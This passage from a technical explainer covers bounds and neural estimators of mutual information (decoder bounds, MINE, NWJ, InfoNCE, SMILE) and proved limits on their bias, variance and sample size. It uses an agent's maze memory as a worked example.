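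Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *MVP-LAM*, used this kind of estimate on real robot data to measure how much information "latent actions", short codes that a model infers from pairs of video frames, carry about the robot's seven-number command. They didn't know the entropy of the commands, so they estimated it by fitting a Gaussian with independent dimensions. They compared methods only within each estimator, and found that a nearest-neighbour estimator and a critic-based one also ranked the same method first. This procedure supports the ranking but doesn't establish the number of bits.

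Poole and colleagues point out that one can compare how much information two variables $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ carry about $X$ without knowing the entropy $h(X)$, because it appears in both bounds and cancels. The difference between the bounds is then the difference between the two decoders' average log probabilities.

Even this comparison can go wrong. *When Branch-Local Shunting Helps* (2026), a study of model neurons, notes that a difference of two lower bounds is not a lower bound on the difference and may have the wrong sign. For example, the maze memory that is right 90% of the time has a bound of 0.32 bits with the decoder that assigns 99% probability to its answer. A memory that is right only 85% of the time but has a perfect decoder has a bound of 0.39 bits, so the worse memory appears to hold more. The comparison is safe only if both decoders are about equally close to ideal, which the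 scores alone don't show.

### Decode the small variable

A decoder can predict either variable from the other, but one direction can be much harder. Suppose an agent's memory holds 1 bit about an image of 84 × 84 pixels, namely whether a sign in it points up or down. Predicting the sign's direction from the memory takes one probability. Predicting the image from the memory takes a distribution over 7,056 pixels, nearly all of which the memory doesn't determine, and every error in that distribution lowers the bound.

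Small decoder errors add up across pixels. If each pixel has independent Gaussian noise and the decoder overestimates its standard deviation by 10%, the divergence is 0.0085 nats per pixel, or 60 nats (87 bits) over the whole image. If the true mutual information is 1 bit, the bound is then −86 bits, even though the decoder would look almost perfect on any single pixel. Poole and colleagues point out that a workable decoder is hard to build when $X$ has many dimensions and much of it stays uncertain given $Y$, as with video.

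Decoding a small summary of the past, such as the cue, avoids the problem and still gives a lower bound on stored information. The cue is a function of the past, so by the data processing inequality $I(M_t;C) \le I(M_t;Z_t)$. If a decoder recovers 0.5 bits about the cue, the memory state holds at least 0.5 bits about the past. The bound doesn't count anything else the memory holds. Probes, the classifiers that researchers train on a network's activations, are decoders of this kind. An action is usually a small variable too, so the approach also suits measuring memory use, once the bound accounts for the current observation.

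### An upper bound from a known encoder

A lower bound of 0.5 bits leaves open whether the truth is 0.6 or 60. An upper bound is available if the encoder density $p(y\mid x)$ can be computed. The unknown part is then the overall distribution $p(y)$, and a model $q(y)$ takes its place:

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y)}\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y)\,\|\,q(y)\big) \le \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,q(y)\big)\Big].$$

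Here, dropping the divergence makes the result too high unless $q(y)$ matches $p(y)$. Poole and colleagues also credit this upper bound to Barber and Agakov, although the 2003 paper contains only the lower bound. Designers also use the upper bound as a training penalty to stop a network from keeping more information than its task needs.

In the Gaussian example, the encoder is $Y = 0.9X$ plus noise of variance 0.19. Guessing that $Y$ has variance 2, when it is really 1, gives an upper bound of 0.927 nats. Together with the poor decoder's lower bound of 0.525, this places the true mutual information, 0.830, in a fairly wide interval. A decoder slope of 0.8 and a guessed variance of 1.1 narrow the interval to between 0.805 and 0.833. We can compute the interval's width without knowing the true mutual information, which we would need to compute the error of either bound alone.

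The model $q(y)$ can be computed from a batch of $K$ pairs instead of trained. For each pair, Poole and colleagues average the encoder density of $y$ over the other $K-1$ inputs, which gives an upper bound on the mutual information. Including the pair's own input in the average gives a lower bound, so one batch gives both. The upper bound is unreliable when the batch is small, and the lower bound cannot exceed $\log K$.

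*Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a different upper bound, which reuses the decoder. It draws $x$ from $q(x\mid y)$ instead of from the data, and it exceeds the true mutual information by the average divergence in the opposite order, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$. For the maze decoder that outputs 99%, this gives 0.63 bits, so a single miscalibrated decoder bounds the true value of 0.53 between 0.32 and 0.63. The lower bound needs only the density of $X$, but the upper bound needs the full joint density, which in practice means data from a simulator or a generative model with known formulas.

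The encoder-based upper bound has a weaker requirement, but an ordinary recurrent agent still doesn't meet it. The agent's memory state is a deterministic function of the past, so $p(m\mid z)$ is concentrated at a single value, and the bound is infinite for any smooth $q(m)$. A designer can make it finite by adding Gaussian noise of known size to the memory vector after the network has computed it. The agent must then act on the noisy vector, or the bound describes a memory that the agent doesn't use.

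## Lower bounds from a critic that compares true and shuffled pairs

Decoding camera images is difficult because small errors add up across pixels and the entropy of the images is unknown. Both problems go away if the decoder starts from the true distribution of images and a network only reweights them. Suppose $X$ is the image an agent sees at the start of the maze and its memory state $Y$ encodes "up". A reweighted decoder can double the weight of every image with an up sign and give the others zero weight, without modeling what images look like.

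### Reweighting the data

Poole and colleagues write such a decoder as

$$q(x\mid y) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{f(x,y)}}{Z(y)}, \qquad Z(y) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\big[e^{f(x,y)}\big].$$

The critic $f$ is a network that takes a pair and returns one number, which should be high if $x$ and $y$ belong together. The normalising constant $Z(y)$ is the average weight, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add to one. The logarithm of this decoder is $\log p(x) + f(x,y) - \log Z(y)$. The average of $\log p(x)$ is exactly $-H(X)$, so when we put the decoder into the decoder bound, the unknown entropy cancels:

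$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[f(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(y)}[\log Z(y)].$$

The bound is exact when the decoder equals the true conditional distribution, which requires

$$f(x,y) = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} + c(y).$$

The fraction is the density ratio, which is the joint probability divided by the probability under independence. For the maze memory that is right 90% of the time, it is 1.8 for a match and 0.2 for a mismatch. The function $c(y)$ can be anything, because $Z(y)$ changes by the same factor and cancels it.

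The remaining term, $\log Z(y)$, is the logarithm of an average over all possible $x$, which we can estimate only roughly from a finite sample. The bounds below differ in how they handle this term.

### The Donsker–Varadhan and NWJ bounds

The logarithm curves downwards, so an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. This is Jensen's inequality, and it gives $\mathbb{E}[\log Z(y)] \le \log \mathbb{E}[Z(y)]$. Subtracting the larger quantity can only lower the result, so

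$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[f] - \log \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}[e^f].$$

This is the Donsker–Varadhan (DV) bound. The first average runs over true pairs and the second over independent ones. The best critic is the log density ratio plus any constant, since adding a constant changes both terms equally. The constant can no longer vary with $y$.

The second bound replaces the logarithm with a straight line. For any positive $a$,

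$$\log z \le \frac{z}{a} + \log a - 1,$$

because the right-hand side is the tangent to the curve at $z = a$. Setting $a = e$ gives $\log z \le z/e$, and applying this to the DV bound yields the NWJ bound of Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan:

$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[f] - \frac{1}{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}[e^f].$$

For any fixed critic, NWJ is therefore never higher than DV. The tangent touches the curve at only one point, so NWJ has a single best critic, the log density ratio plus 1.

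A crude critic for the maze memory shows the difference. Its score $f$ is 1 if cue and memory match and 0 otherwise. True pairs match 90% of the time, so their average score is 0.9. Independent pairs match 50% of the time, so their average of $e^f$ is $(e+1)/2 = 1.859$. The true information is 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats.

| Constant added to every score | DV (nats) | NWJ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.280 | 0.216 |
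| 0.38 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.280 | −2.15 |

The NWJ bound equals the DV bound only if the critic has the right additive constant. Neither bound reaches the true mutual information of 0.368 nats, because this critic scores matches only 1 higher than mismatches, while the best critic scores them $\ln 9 = 2.20$ higher.

### Training a critic with MINE

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, made the DV bound into a training procedure for neural networks, known as MINE. To measure what an agent's memory state holds about the cue, the steps are:

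1. Take a batch of recorded pairs, such as the cue and the memory state at the junction from each of 100 episodes.
2. Shuffle the memory states within the batch, so that each cue gets a memory state from another episode. These pairs stand in for independent draws.
3. Run the critic on both sets. Compute the mean score of the true pairs minus the logarithm of the mean of $e^f$ over the shuffled pairs.
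4. Change the critic's weights slightly in the direction that raises this value, and repeat with new batches until it stops rising.
5. Freeze the critic and compute the value once more on pairs that played no part in training.

Step 4 needs a correction because the gradient of the logarithm is a ratio of two averages, and the ratio of two batch averages is a biased estimate of it. Belghazi and colleagues replace the denominator with a moving average over recent batches, which makes the bias arbitrarily small if the learning rate is small enough.

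Step 5 departs from their definition, which takes the highest value the network reaches on the samples themselves. As with a decoder, computing the value on the training pairs rewards memorisation. The critic can give each of those pairs a score of 10 and everything else 0. If no shuffled pair is also a true one, the value is 10 nats even for pure noise, and a score of 100 would give 100 nats. *On Mutual Information Neural Estimation for Localization* (2025) lists overfitting, the limited number of samples and numerical instability in the exponential among the reasons why MINE does not guarantee a lower bound.

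The shuffling method also affects the estimate. A random shuffle leaves one pair intact on average, however large the batch, so some researchers use a derangement, a shuffle that leaves none. Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026), in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, trained critics on the internal activations of a protein language model and evaluated each frozen critic with several shuffles of the same held-out data. A cyclic shift, which moves every item the same number of places along the list, gave estimates that averaged only 70% to 74% of those from the other shuffles. A shift is especially risky with agents because neighbouring records often come from the same episode. A "shuffled" pair would then join a memory state to the cue it came from, and the estimate would fall towards zero.

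Estimates can also differ a lot between training runs. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues ran the same code with the same data and random seed on two machines with different graphics processors, and got held-out estimates of −0.064 and 0.623 nats. This was one case, but it is a good reason to train several critics.

### Why the MINE estimate is not a bound

The DV inequality holds for exact averages, but step 5 uses a finite sample. By Jensen's inequality again, the logarithm of a sample mean is too low on average. The estimate subtracts this logarithm, so sampling raises the estimate on average. An imperfect critic lowers it, and either effect can be larger, so the MINE estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound, as Poole and colleagues point out.

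Suppose we use the best critic for the maze memory but only two shuffled pairs. The mean of the density ratio is 1.8 if both match (probability ¼), 1 if one does (½) and 0.2 if neither does (¼). Its logarithm averages

$$\tfrac14(0.588) + \tfrac12(0) + \tfrac14(-1.609) = -0.255,$$

so the estimate averages 0.62 nats, or 0.90 bits, when the truth is 0.53 bits. With 100 shuffled pairs, the excess is only about 0.003 nats, but the number of pairs needed grows steeply with the amount of information.

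Poole and colleagues restore a valid bound by using the tangent line with a value of $a$ fixed in advance:

$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[f] - \frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}[e^f] - \log a + 1.$$

This bound doesn't take the logarithm of a sample mean, so its finite-sample estimate equals the bound on average, and that average never exceeds the mutual information. A single estimate can still exceed it by chance. Setting $a = e$ gives NWJ. In the general form, which they call TUBA, $a$ can depend on $y$. They also show that MINE's corrected gradient is exactly the gradient of this bound with $a$ set to the moving average. One can therefore train a critic as in MINE and change only the formula in step 5.

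A poor choice of $a$ loosens the bound but does not invalidate it, as long as $a$ is chosen using data other than the evaluation sample. If $a$ is the mean of $e^f$ over the evaluation sample, the formula reduces to the MINE estimate, with its bias. Mroueh, Melnyk and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Mutual Information Estimation*, train $\log a$ as an extra parameter alongside the critic. The bound equals DV when $\log a$ is at its best value, and the gradients are unbiased.

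The critic doesn't have to be trained on the bound, because the inequalities hold for any function $f$. Poole and colleagues found NWJ training unstable because of the exponential, so they instead trained a classifier to tell true pairs from shuffled ones. This gave an equally accurate density ratio with less variance. With equal numbers of both kinds, the ideal classifier's log-odds equal the log density ratio. Adding 1 to the log-odds turns them into a critic for the NWJ formula, and the formula still gives a lower bound.

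### InfoNCE

MINE uses one normalising constant for the whole batch. InfoNCE computes a separate one for each $y$. Aaron van den Oord, Yazhe Li and Oriol Vinyals introduced it in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) as a way to train networks without labels. From a batch of $K$ true pairs, it computes

$$I_{\mathrm{NCE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K \log\frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K e^{f(x_j,y_i)}}\right].$$

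This amounts to a multiple-choice test. For each $y_i$, the critic scores all $K$ candidates for $x$, exactly one of which is the true partner. The estimate is $\log K$ minus the average log loss on the test.

The 2018 derivation relied on an approximation, and Poole and colleagues gave a proof without one. It starts from the fact that $K-1$ extra values of $x$, drawn independently, carry no information about $y$. So $I(X_1;Y)$ equals $I(X_1,\ldots,X_K;Y)$, and NWJ applies to the whole set. As its critic, use

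$$1 + \log\frac{e^{f(x_1,y)}}{m}, \qquad m = \frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K e^{f(x_j,y)}.$$

The term that NWJ subtracts is then the average of $e^{f(x_1,y)}/m$ when $y$ is independent of every $x$. In that case $x_1$ is interchangeable with the other candidates, so we can replace the numerator with its average over all $K$ candidates. That average is $m$, so the term equals 1. Subtracting it cancels the 1 in the critic and leaves InfoNCE.

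The best critic is again the log density ratio plus any function $c(y)$, because adding $c(y)$ multiplies all $K$ candidates' weights by the same factor.

In a batch of four episodes from the maze, the cues were up, up, up and down, and the memory matched the cue in all four. The table gives $e^f$ for the best critic.

| Memory | Cue 1 (up) | Cue 2 (up) | Cue 3 (up) | Cue 4 (down) | Mean | True partner ÷ mean | Log (nats) |
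|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: up | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.29 | 0.251 |
| 2: up | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.29 | 0.251 |
| 3: up | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.29 | 0.251 |
| 4: down | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.00 | 1.099 |

The last column averages 0.463 nats, or 0.67 bits. This is above the true value of 0.53 bits because the batch happens to contain no memory errors. Over many batches of four, the same critic averages 0.41 bits.

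### The log K ceiling

InfoNCE can never return more than $\log K$. Every $e^f$ is positive, so the mean over the $K$ candidates is at least the true partner's own share of it:

$$\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K e^{f(x_j,y_i)} \ge \frac1K e^{f(x_i,y_i)}.$$

Each ratio inside the logarithm is therefore at most $K$, so each logarithm is at most $\log K$, and so is their average. This limit holds for any data and any critic. A batch of 64 caps the estimate at 6 bits, and a batch of 1,024 caps it at 10 bits. Measuring 20 bits of stored information would require a batch of more than a million.

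InfoNCE also underestimates mutual information even when the true value is below the ceiling. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that InfoNCE estimates a different quantity, which is smaller than the mutual information for any finite $K$ unless the variables are independent. The mean in the denominator includes the true partner's score, which is usually high, so the mean tends to be too large and the estimate too low.

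When the true information is 2 bits, Ryu and colleagues give upper limits on InfoNCE of 1.19 bits with $K = 4$ and 1.93 bits with $K = 64$. These limits are too low because the derivation applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction. For example, a memory that perfectly records one of four equally likely cues holds 2 bits, and InfoNCE with the best critic averages 1.32 bits for $K = 4$ and 1.97 bits for $K = 64$. InfoNCE still underestimates the information, but by less than the paper's formula gives.

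Ryu and colleagues also propose a modification, InfoNCE-anchor, that adds a "none of these" option to the multiple-choice test. The critic can score that option correctly only if its outputs have the right absolute level, which removes the arbitrary $c(y)$. The estimate is then the average learned log ratio over true pairs. It isn't a lower bound, because a critic that doubled every ratio would raise the estimate by one bit.

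### Between NWJ and InfoNCE

InfoNCE is steady from batch to batch but has a ceiling, while NWJ has no ceiling but fluctuates widely. Poole and colleagues interpolate between them by mixing the batch mean $m$ with a trained positive function $q(y)$. With

$$r = \frac{e^{f(x_1,y)}}{\alpha\, m + (1-\alpha)\,q(y)},$$

the bound is

$$I(X;Y) \ge 1 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[\log r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{indep}}[r],$$

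where $y$ is the partner of $x_1$ in the first average and independent of all $K$ candidates in the second. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives InfoNCE and $\alpha = 0$ gives NWJ. The ceiling rises to $\log(K/\alpha)$, so a batch of 64 with $\alpha = 0.01$ can reach 12.6 bits instead of 6.

For $\alpha$ below 1, the subtracted term no longer equals exactly 1, so it has to be estimated from a $y$ that is not paired with any of the candidates. Poole and colleagues hold one pair out of the batch for this. The best $\alpha$ depends on the batch size and on the true mutual information, which is unknown.

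### Clipping the ratio

MINE fluctuates because a few shuffled pairs with very large $e^f$ can dominate the average. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, limit their influence by clipping:

$$I_{\mathrm{SMILE}} = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[f] - \log\mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}\big[\mathrm{clip}(e^f, e^{-\tau}, e^{\tau})\big].$$

SMILE clips $e^f$ to the range from $e^{-\tau}$ to $e^\tau$. A small $\tau$ gives a steadier estimate, and as $\tau$ grows the formula approaches MINE. SMILE stands for Smoothed Mutual Information "Lower-bound" Estimator, and Song and Ermon included the quotation marks in the name.

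With clipping, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound, even with exact averages and a perfect critic. Suppose a memory records perfectly which of 1,024 equally likely cues appeared, so it holds 10 bits of information about the cue. The density ratio is 1,024 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. With $\tau = 5$, these become 148 and 0.0067, and the average over independent pairs falls from 1 to 0.152. The estimate is $6.93 - \ln 0.152 = 8.82$ nats, or 12.7 bits, which is more than the entropy of the cue.

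Maximising the SMILE formula directly would be worse because, as Rahimimovassagh and colleagues note, only the second term is clipped, so a critic can ignore its input and raise its score without limit by returning an ever larger constant. Song and Ermon therefore train the critic as a classifier and use the formula only for evaluation.

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues also tested a version that clips both terms. A clipped critic is still a critic, so the DV inequality holds for it when the averages are exact. However, neither term can contribute more than $\tau$, so the value can't exceed $2\tau$ nats.

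### Separable and joint critics

A joint critic concatenates $x$ and $y$ and feeds them to one network. A separable critic processes them in two networks and takes the inner product of the outputs, $f(x,y) = h(x)^{\top}g(y)$. InfoNCE scores every $x$ in the batch against every $y$, so for a batch of $N$ pairs a joint critic needs $N^2$ forward passes, while a separable critic needs only $2N$, followed by inner products that take little compute. With 1,024 pairs, that is about a million passes against 2,048. For MINE with a single shuffle, a joint critic also needs only $2N$ passes.

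A separable critic can only produce scores that are inner products of its two output vectors. For the maze memory, vectors of length one are enough. If up is coded as +1 and down as −1, and $f$ is 1.10 times the product of the two codes, matches score 1.10 and mismatches score −1.10, which gives the best critic's gap of $\ln 9$. More complicated relationships need longer output vectors or larger networks. On two synthetic problems, Poole and colleagues found that separable critics generally did worse than joint ones with NWJ, while InfoNCE and the interpolated bound depended less on the choice of critic.

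### InfoNCE without a critic

Since InfoNCE tolerates any added function of $y$, $\log p(y\mid x)$ is also a best critic. If we can compute this conditional density, there is nothing to train:

$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\log\frac{p(y_i\mid x_i)}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K p(y_i\mid x_j)}\right].$$

This is the single-batch lower bound described earlier, which is therefore a special case of InfoNCE. It has no critic to train, so it can't overfit.

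An agent that samples its actions from probabilities it computes supplies such a density. Let $X$ be the memory state at the junction and $Y$ the turn, and suppose the agent turns in the remembered direction with probability 0.9. Take four episodes with memories up, up, up and down in which the agent followed its memory each time. For an upward turn, the four memories give probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.7, and the logarithm of 0.9/0.7 is 0.251. For the downward turn, the mean is 0.3 and the logarithm of 0.9/0.3 is 1.099. These match the last column of the table above because each probability is half the corresponding density ratio, and the factor of one half cancels. The calculation is this simple because the observation at the junction is always the same. If it varied, the turns could also reflect what the agent currently sees.

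## Proved limits on bias, variance and sample size

An estimate from a critic can miss the true mutual information because the bound falls short even with a perfect critic, because training did not find the best critic, or because a finite sample makes the averages fluctuate. The maze memory that is right 90% of the time, and so holds 0.368 nats about the cue, gives an example of each:

- **Gap of the bound.** InfoNCE with the best critic and $K = 4$ averages 0.281 nats, which is 0.087 too low.
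- **Critic error.** The DV bound with the crude critic that scores matches 1 and mismatches 0 is 0.280 nats, which is 0.088 too low.
- **Sampling noise.** NWJ with the best critic has neither of these errors, but computed from 64 true and 64 shuffled pairs it has a standard deviation of 0.13 nats.

More evaluation data reduces only the sampling noise, whose standard deviation falls to 0.013 nats with 6,400 pairs of each kind. More training data helps a critic that overfits, but not one that is too small or stopped training too early. Increasing $K$ shrinks InfoNCE's gap, but adding batches of the same size does not. The variance and bias results below assume the best critic, so estimates from a trained critic can be worse.

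### Variance that grows exponentially

Let $r$ be the density ratio of a pair. With the best critic, $\log r + 1$, the NWJ estimate from $m$ true and $n$ shuffled pairs is

$$\hat I_{\mathrm{NWJ}} = \frac1m\sum_{\text{true}}\log r \;+\; \Big(1 - \frac1n\sum_{\text{shuffled}} r\Big).$$

The average of $r$ over independent pairs is exactly 1, so the bracket has mean zero and contributes only noise. Song and Ermon bound this noise from below. Write $P$ for the distribution of true pairs and $Q$ for that of independent pairs. Then

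$$\mathrm{Var}_Q(r) = \mathbb{E}_Q[r^2] - 1 = \mathbb{E}_P[r] - 1 \ge e^{\mathbb{E}_P[\log r]} - 1 = e^{I} - 1.$$

The second step holds because weighting independent pairs by $r$ turns them into true pairs, and the inequality is Jensen's. It follows that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat I_{\mathrm{NWJ}}) \ge \frac{e^{I}-1}{n}.$$

This holds for every $n$, provided that $r$ has finite variance and the shuffled pairs are independent of each other and of the true pairs. For the DV estimate, which takes the logarithm of the mean, Song and Ermon prove only that $n$ times the variance is at least $e^I - 1$ in the limit as $n$ goes to infinity, so their theorem does not bound the variance of MINE with a batch of 64.

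| True information (nats) | Smallest possible SD of NWJ, 64 shuffled pairs | SD for Gaussian pairs, 64 shuffled pairs | Fewest shuffled pairs for an SD of 0.1 | Smallest $K$ whose ceiling reaches the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 172 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 639 | 8 |
| 5 | 1.52 | 18.6 | 14,741 | 149 |
| 10 | 18.6 | 2,753 | 2.2 million | 22,027 |

The Gaussian column includes only the noise from the shuffled pairs. Its values are much higher than the minimum because the average of $r$ over true Gaussian pairs is $e^{2I}$, not $e^I$.

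The perfect memory for 1,024 equally likely cues, which holds 6.93 nats, attains the minimum. In 94% of batches, none of the 64 shuffled pairs match, so $r$ is 0 for all of them and the NWJ estimate is 7.93 nats, exactly 1 too high. (The DV estimate is then infinite, because it takes the logarithm of zero.) In almost all other batches, one pair matches and the NWJ estimate is −8.07 nats. The average over all batches is 6.93, but a few batches will probably all give 7.93.

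This noise is manageable for an agent that has to remember one or two bits, but it is a serious problem for stored information, which can run to tens of bits.

The variance depends on the critic as well as the data. Wunder, Groß and colleagues (2021), in *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation*, extend the DV result to any critic $f$. Reweighting independent pairs by $e^f$ gives a new distribution, and the exponent is now that distribution's divergence from $Q$. An overfitted critic with extreme scores can therefore give a noisy estimate even when the true information is small.

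Clipping the ratios to between $e^{-\tau}$ and $e^{\tau}$, as SMILE does, limits the variance of the mean of $n$ ratios to $(e^{\tau}-e^{-\tau})^2/4n$. (Song and Ermon omit the square, which must be a mistake, because a perfect memory for 148 equally likely cues gives a variance of about $147/n$, while their formula with $\tau = 5$ gives a maximum of only $37/n$.) If the critic is correct, the variance is at most about $e^\tau/n$, so $\tau = 5$ keeps it near the minimum for 5 nats of information. *Deep Learning Models for Physical Layer Communications* (2025) describes an estimator, f-DIME, that avoids the average over shuffled pairs. Its variance stays finite at high information, but, like InfoNCE-anchor, it does not give a lower bound.

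### How many samples the normalising term needs

Averaging $r$ over shuffled pairs is a case of importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution from weighted samples of another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of the divergence between the two distributions, which here is $e^I$. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives their inequalities in full. Let $\bar r$ be the mean of $r$ over $n$ shuffled pairs, which should be 1. For any $t \ge 0$,

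$$\mathbb{E}\,|\bar r - 1| \le e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P(\log r > I + t/2)} \quad\text{if } n = e^{I+t},$$

$$\Pr(\bar r \ge 1-\delta) \le e^{-t/2} + \frac{P(\log r \le I - t/2)}{1-\delta} \quad\text{if } n = e^{I-t}.$$

The pointwise mutual information of a pair is $\log r$, and its average over true pairs is $I$. If $\log r$ is rarely far from $I$, the terms with $P$ are small, and the estimate goes from useless to accurate as $n$ passes $e^I$. With a perfect memory of 10 nats and 55 shuffled pairs ($t = 6$), the chance that $\bar r$ reaches even half its true value is at most 5%.

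Brekelmans and colleagues draw candidates from a trained decoder instead of from shuffled data, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the decoder's gap rather than with the whole mutual information. If $I$ is 10 nats and the gap is 2, this takes on the order of $e^2 \approx 7$ samples instead of $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$. However, like their decoder-based upper bound, this method requires a known joint density.

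### The bias of InfoNCE

An InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed $\log K$, so it cannot reach 10 nats unless $K$ is at least 22,027. With $K = 64$, the limit is 4.16 nats. If the true mutual information is 10 nats, the estimate is then at least 5.84 nats too low, and each further nat of true information raises this minimum bias by one nat.

InfoNCE still underestimates mutual information on average when the batch is just large enough for its ceiling, $\log K$, to reach the true value. A perfect memory of about 22,026 equally likely cues carries 10 nats, but InfoNCE with the best critic and $K = 22{,}027$ averages 9.43 nats, because some of the other candidates also match. Raising the average to 9.9 nats takes about 110,000 candidates.

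Poole and colleagues point out that only evaluation needs such a large batch, because the best critic does not depend on $K$ and can be trained on small batches. With a separable critic, evaluating 22,027 pairs takes 44,054 forward passes and 485 million inner products, which is feasible on one machine, though collecting that many independent episodes from a robot may be harder.

### A limit on every guaranteed lower bound

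McAllester and Stratos prove a limit that applies to all methods, not just to particular bounds. Suppose a procedure takes $N$ independent pairs and returns a number $B$ that is below the true mutual information with probability at least 99%, whatever distribution the pairs come from. Such a procedure is a distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound. The theorem is that for $N \ge 50$ and any distribution, with probability at least 96%,

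$$B \le 2\ln N + 5.$$

For 100,000 pairs the limit is 28.0 nats, or 40 bits, even if the true information is a thousand bits.

Their proof uses entropy, but a shorter argument gives a similar limit. It compares a first world, where observations come from the true distribution, with a second, where each observation is a random pick from a pool of $L$ pairs drawn beforehand from that distribution. The second world has at most $L$ distinct pairs, so its mutual information is at most $\ln L$. If $L$ is much larger than $N^2$, then $N$ picks almost never repeat, and without repeats they look exactly like $N$ draws from the first world. The procedure has to be right in the second world, so it can rarely return more than $\ln L$ in either. With $L = 17N^2$, the chance of a repeat is about 3%, and the limit is $2\ln N + 2.8$.

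Many people quote the limit as $\ln N$, or 11.5 nats for 100,000 samples, as in the online explainer *Why Any Distribution-Free Lower-Bound Estimator for Mutual Information Can’t Beat ln N*. This limit comes from another theorem of McAllester and Stratos, in which the procedure knows the joint distribution $P$ exactly and has samples only from the independent distribution $Q$. Replacing $Q$ with a mixture that draws from $P$ one time in $N$ caps the divergence at $\ln N$. But at least a quarter of the time, a sample of $N$ from the mixture contains no draw from $P$ and looks like a sample from $Q$. McAllester and Stratos call this setting awkward, and for someone who has only recorded pairs, the proved limit is $2\ln N + 5$.

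This contradicts a theorem that Belghazi and colleagues published with MINE, that the required sample size grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced the error to Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of the averaged variable. The MINE proof used the range of the critic's score $f$, but the averaged variable is $e^f$, so the required sample size is exponential in the largest score.

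The theorem limits the lower bounds that can be guaranteed from a sample, but an estimate can exceed that limit. In McAllester and Stratos's Gaussian test, the true information was 106.29 nats, and the best-tuned DV estimate was 61.96 nats after training on 384,000 samples. The limit on a guaranteed bound for that many samples is 30.7 nats. The data alone would not have shown whether 61.96 was too low or too high.

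### Assumptions that raise the limit

The pool argument fails if the procedure can rule out the second world in advance, and knowing the distribution of one variable is enough to do that. Suppose an experimenter shows an agent a random code of 64 fair bits at the start of each episode and trains a decoder to read it from the memory state. The entropy of the code is 64 bits by design, so only the decoder's average loss has to be estimated to compute the decoder bound. If the decoder gives each bit a probability between 0.01 and 0.99, its loss per episode is at most 425 bits, and the confidence interval that McAllester and Stratos give for a bounded loss has a half-width of 6.9 bits with 10,000 new episodes. If the decoder always gives the right value of each bit a probability of 0.99, its average loss is 0.9 bits, and the mutual information between the code and the memory state is at least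 56 bits with 99% confidence. A distribution-free bound from the same 10,000 episodes could not exceed 33.8 bits.

Other assumptions that work, according to the explainer, are a finite set of values, a parametric family and smoothness. The difference-of-entropies estimator instead has no guarantee.

In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) analyse another type of estimator without a guarantee. It compares two diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise from data. One models $X$ alone and the other models $X$ given $Y$. For a fixed degree of smoothness, the number of samples needed grows linearly with the dimension of $X$. But the smoothness depends on the mutual information $I$. For two Gaussian variables, the constant that measures how steeply the model's output must change grows roughly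 as $e^{2I}$.

These models also always receive data with some noise. Foresti and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian pair with correlation $1 - 10^{-9}$, whose mutual information is 10.0 nats. Adding independent noise of variance 0.001 to each variable reduces it to 3.1 nats.

### Rounding error and rare events

Foresti and colleagues also describe two difficulties that don't come from any particular bound. The first is numerical. For two Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$,

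$$I = -\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2), \qquad \frac{dI}{d\rho} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho^2} \approx e^{2I} \text{ for large } I.$$

An error of $10^{-6}$ in $\rho$ changes the computed mutual information by 0.02 nats when the true value is 5 nats, but by about half a nat when the true value is 6.56 nats, which corresponds to $\rho = 1 - 10^{-6}$. Foresti and colleagues take $10^{-6}$ as roughly the precision of 32-bit numbers, and note that their estimates stopped rising close to 6.56 nats.

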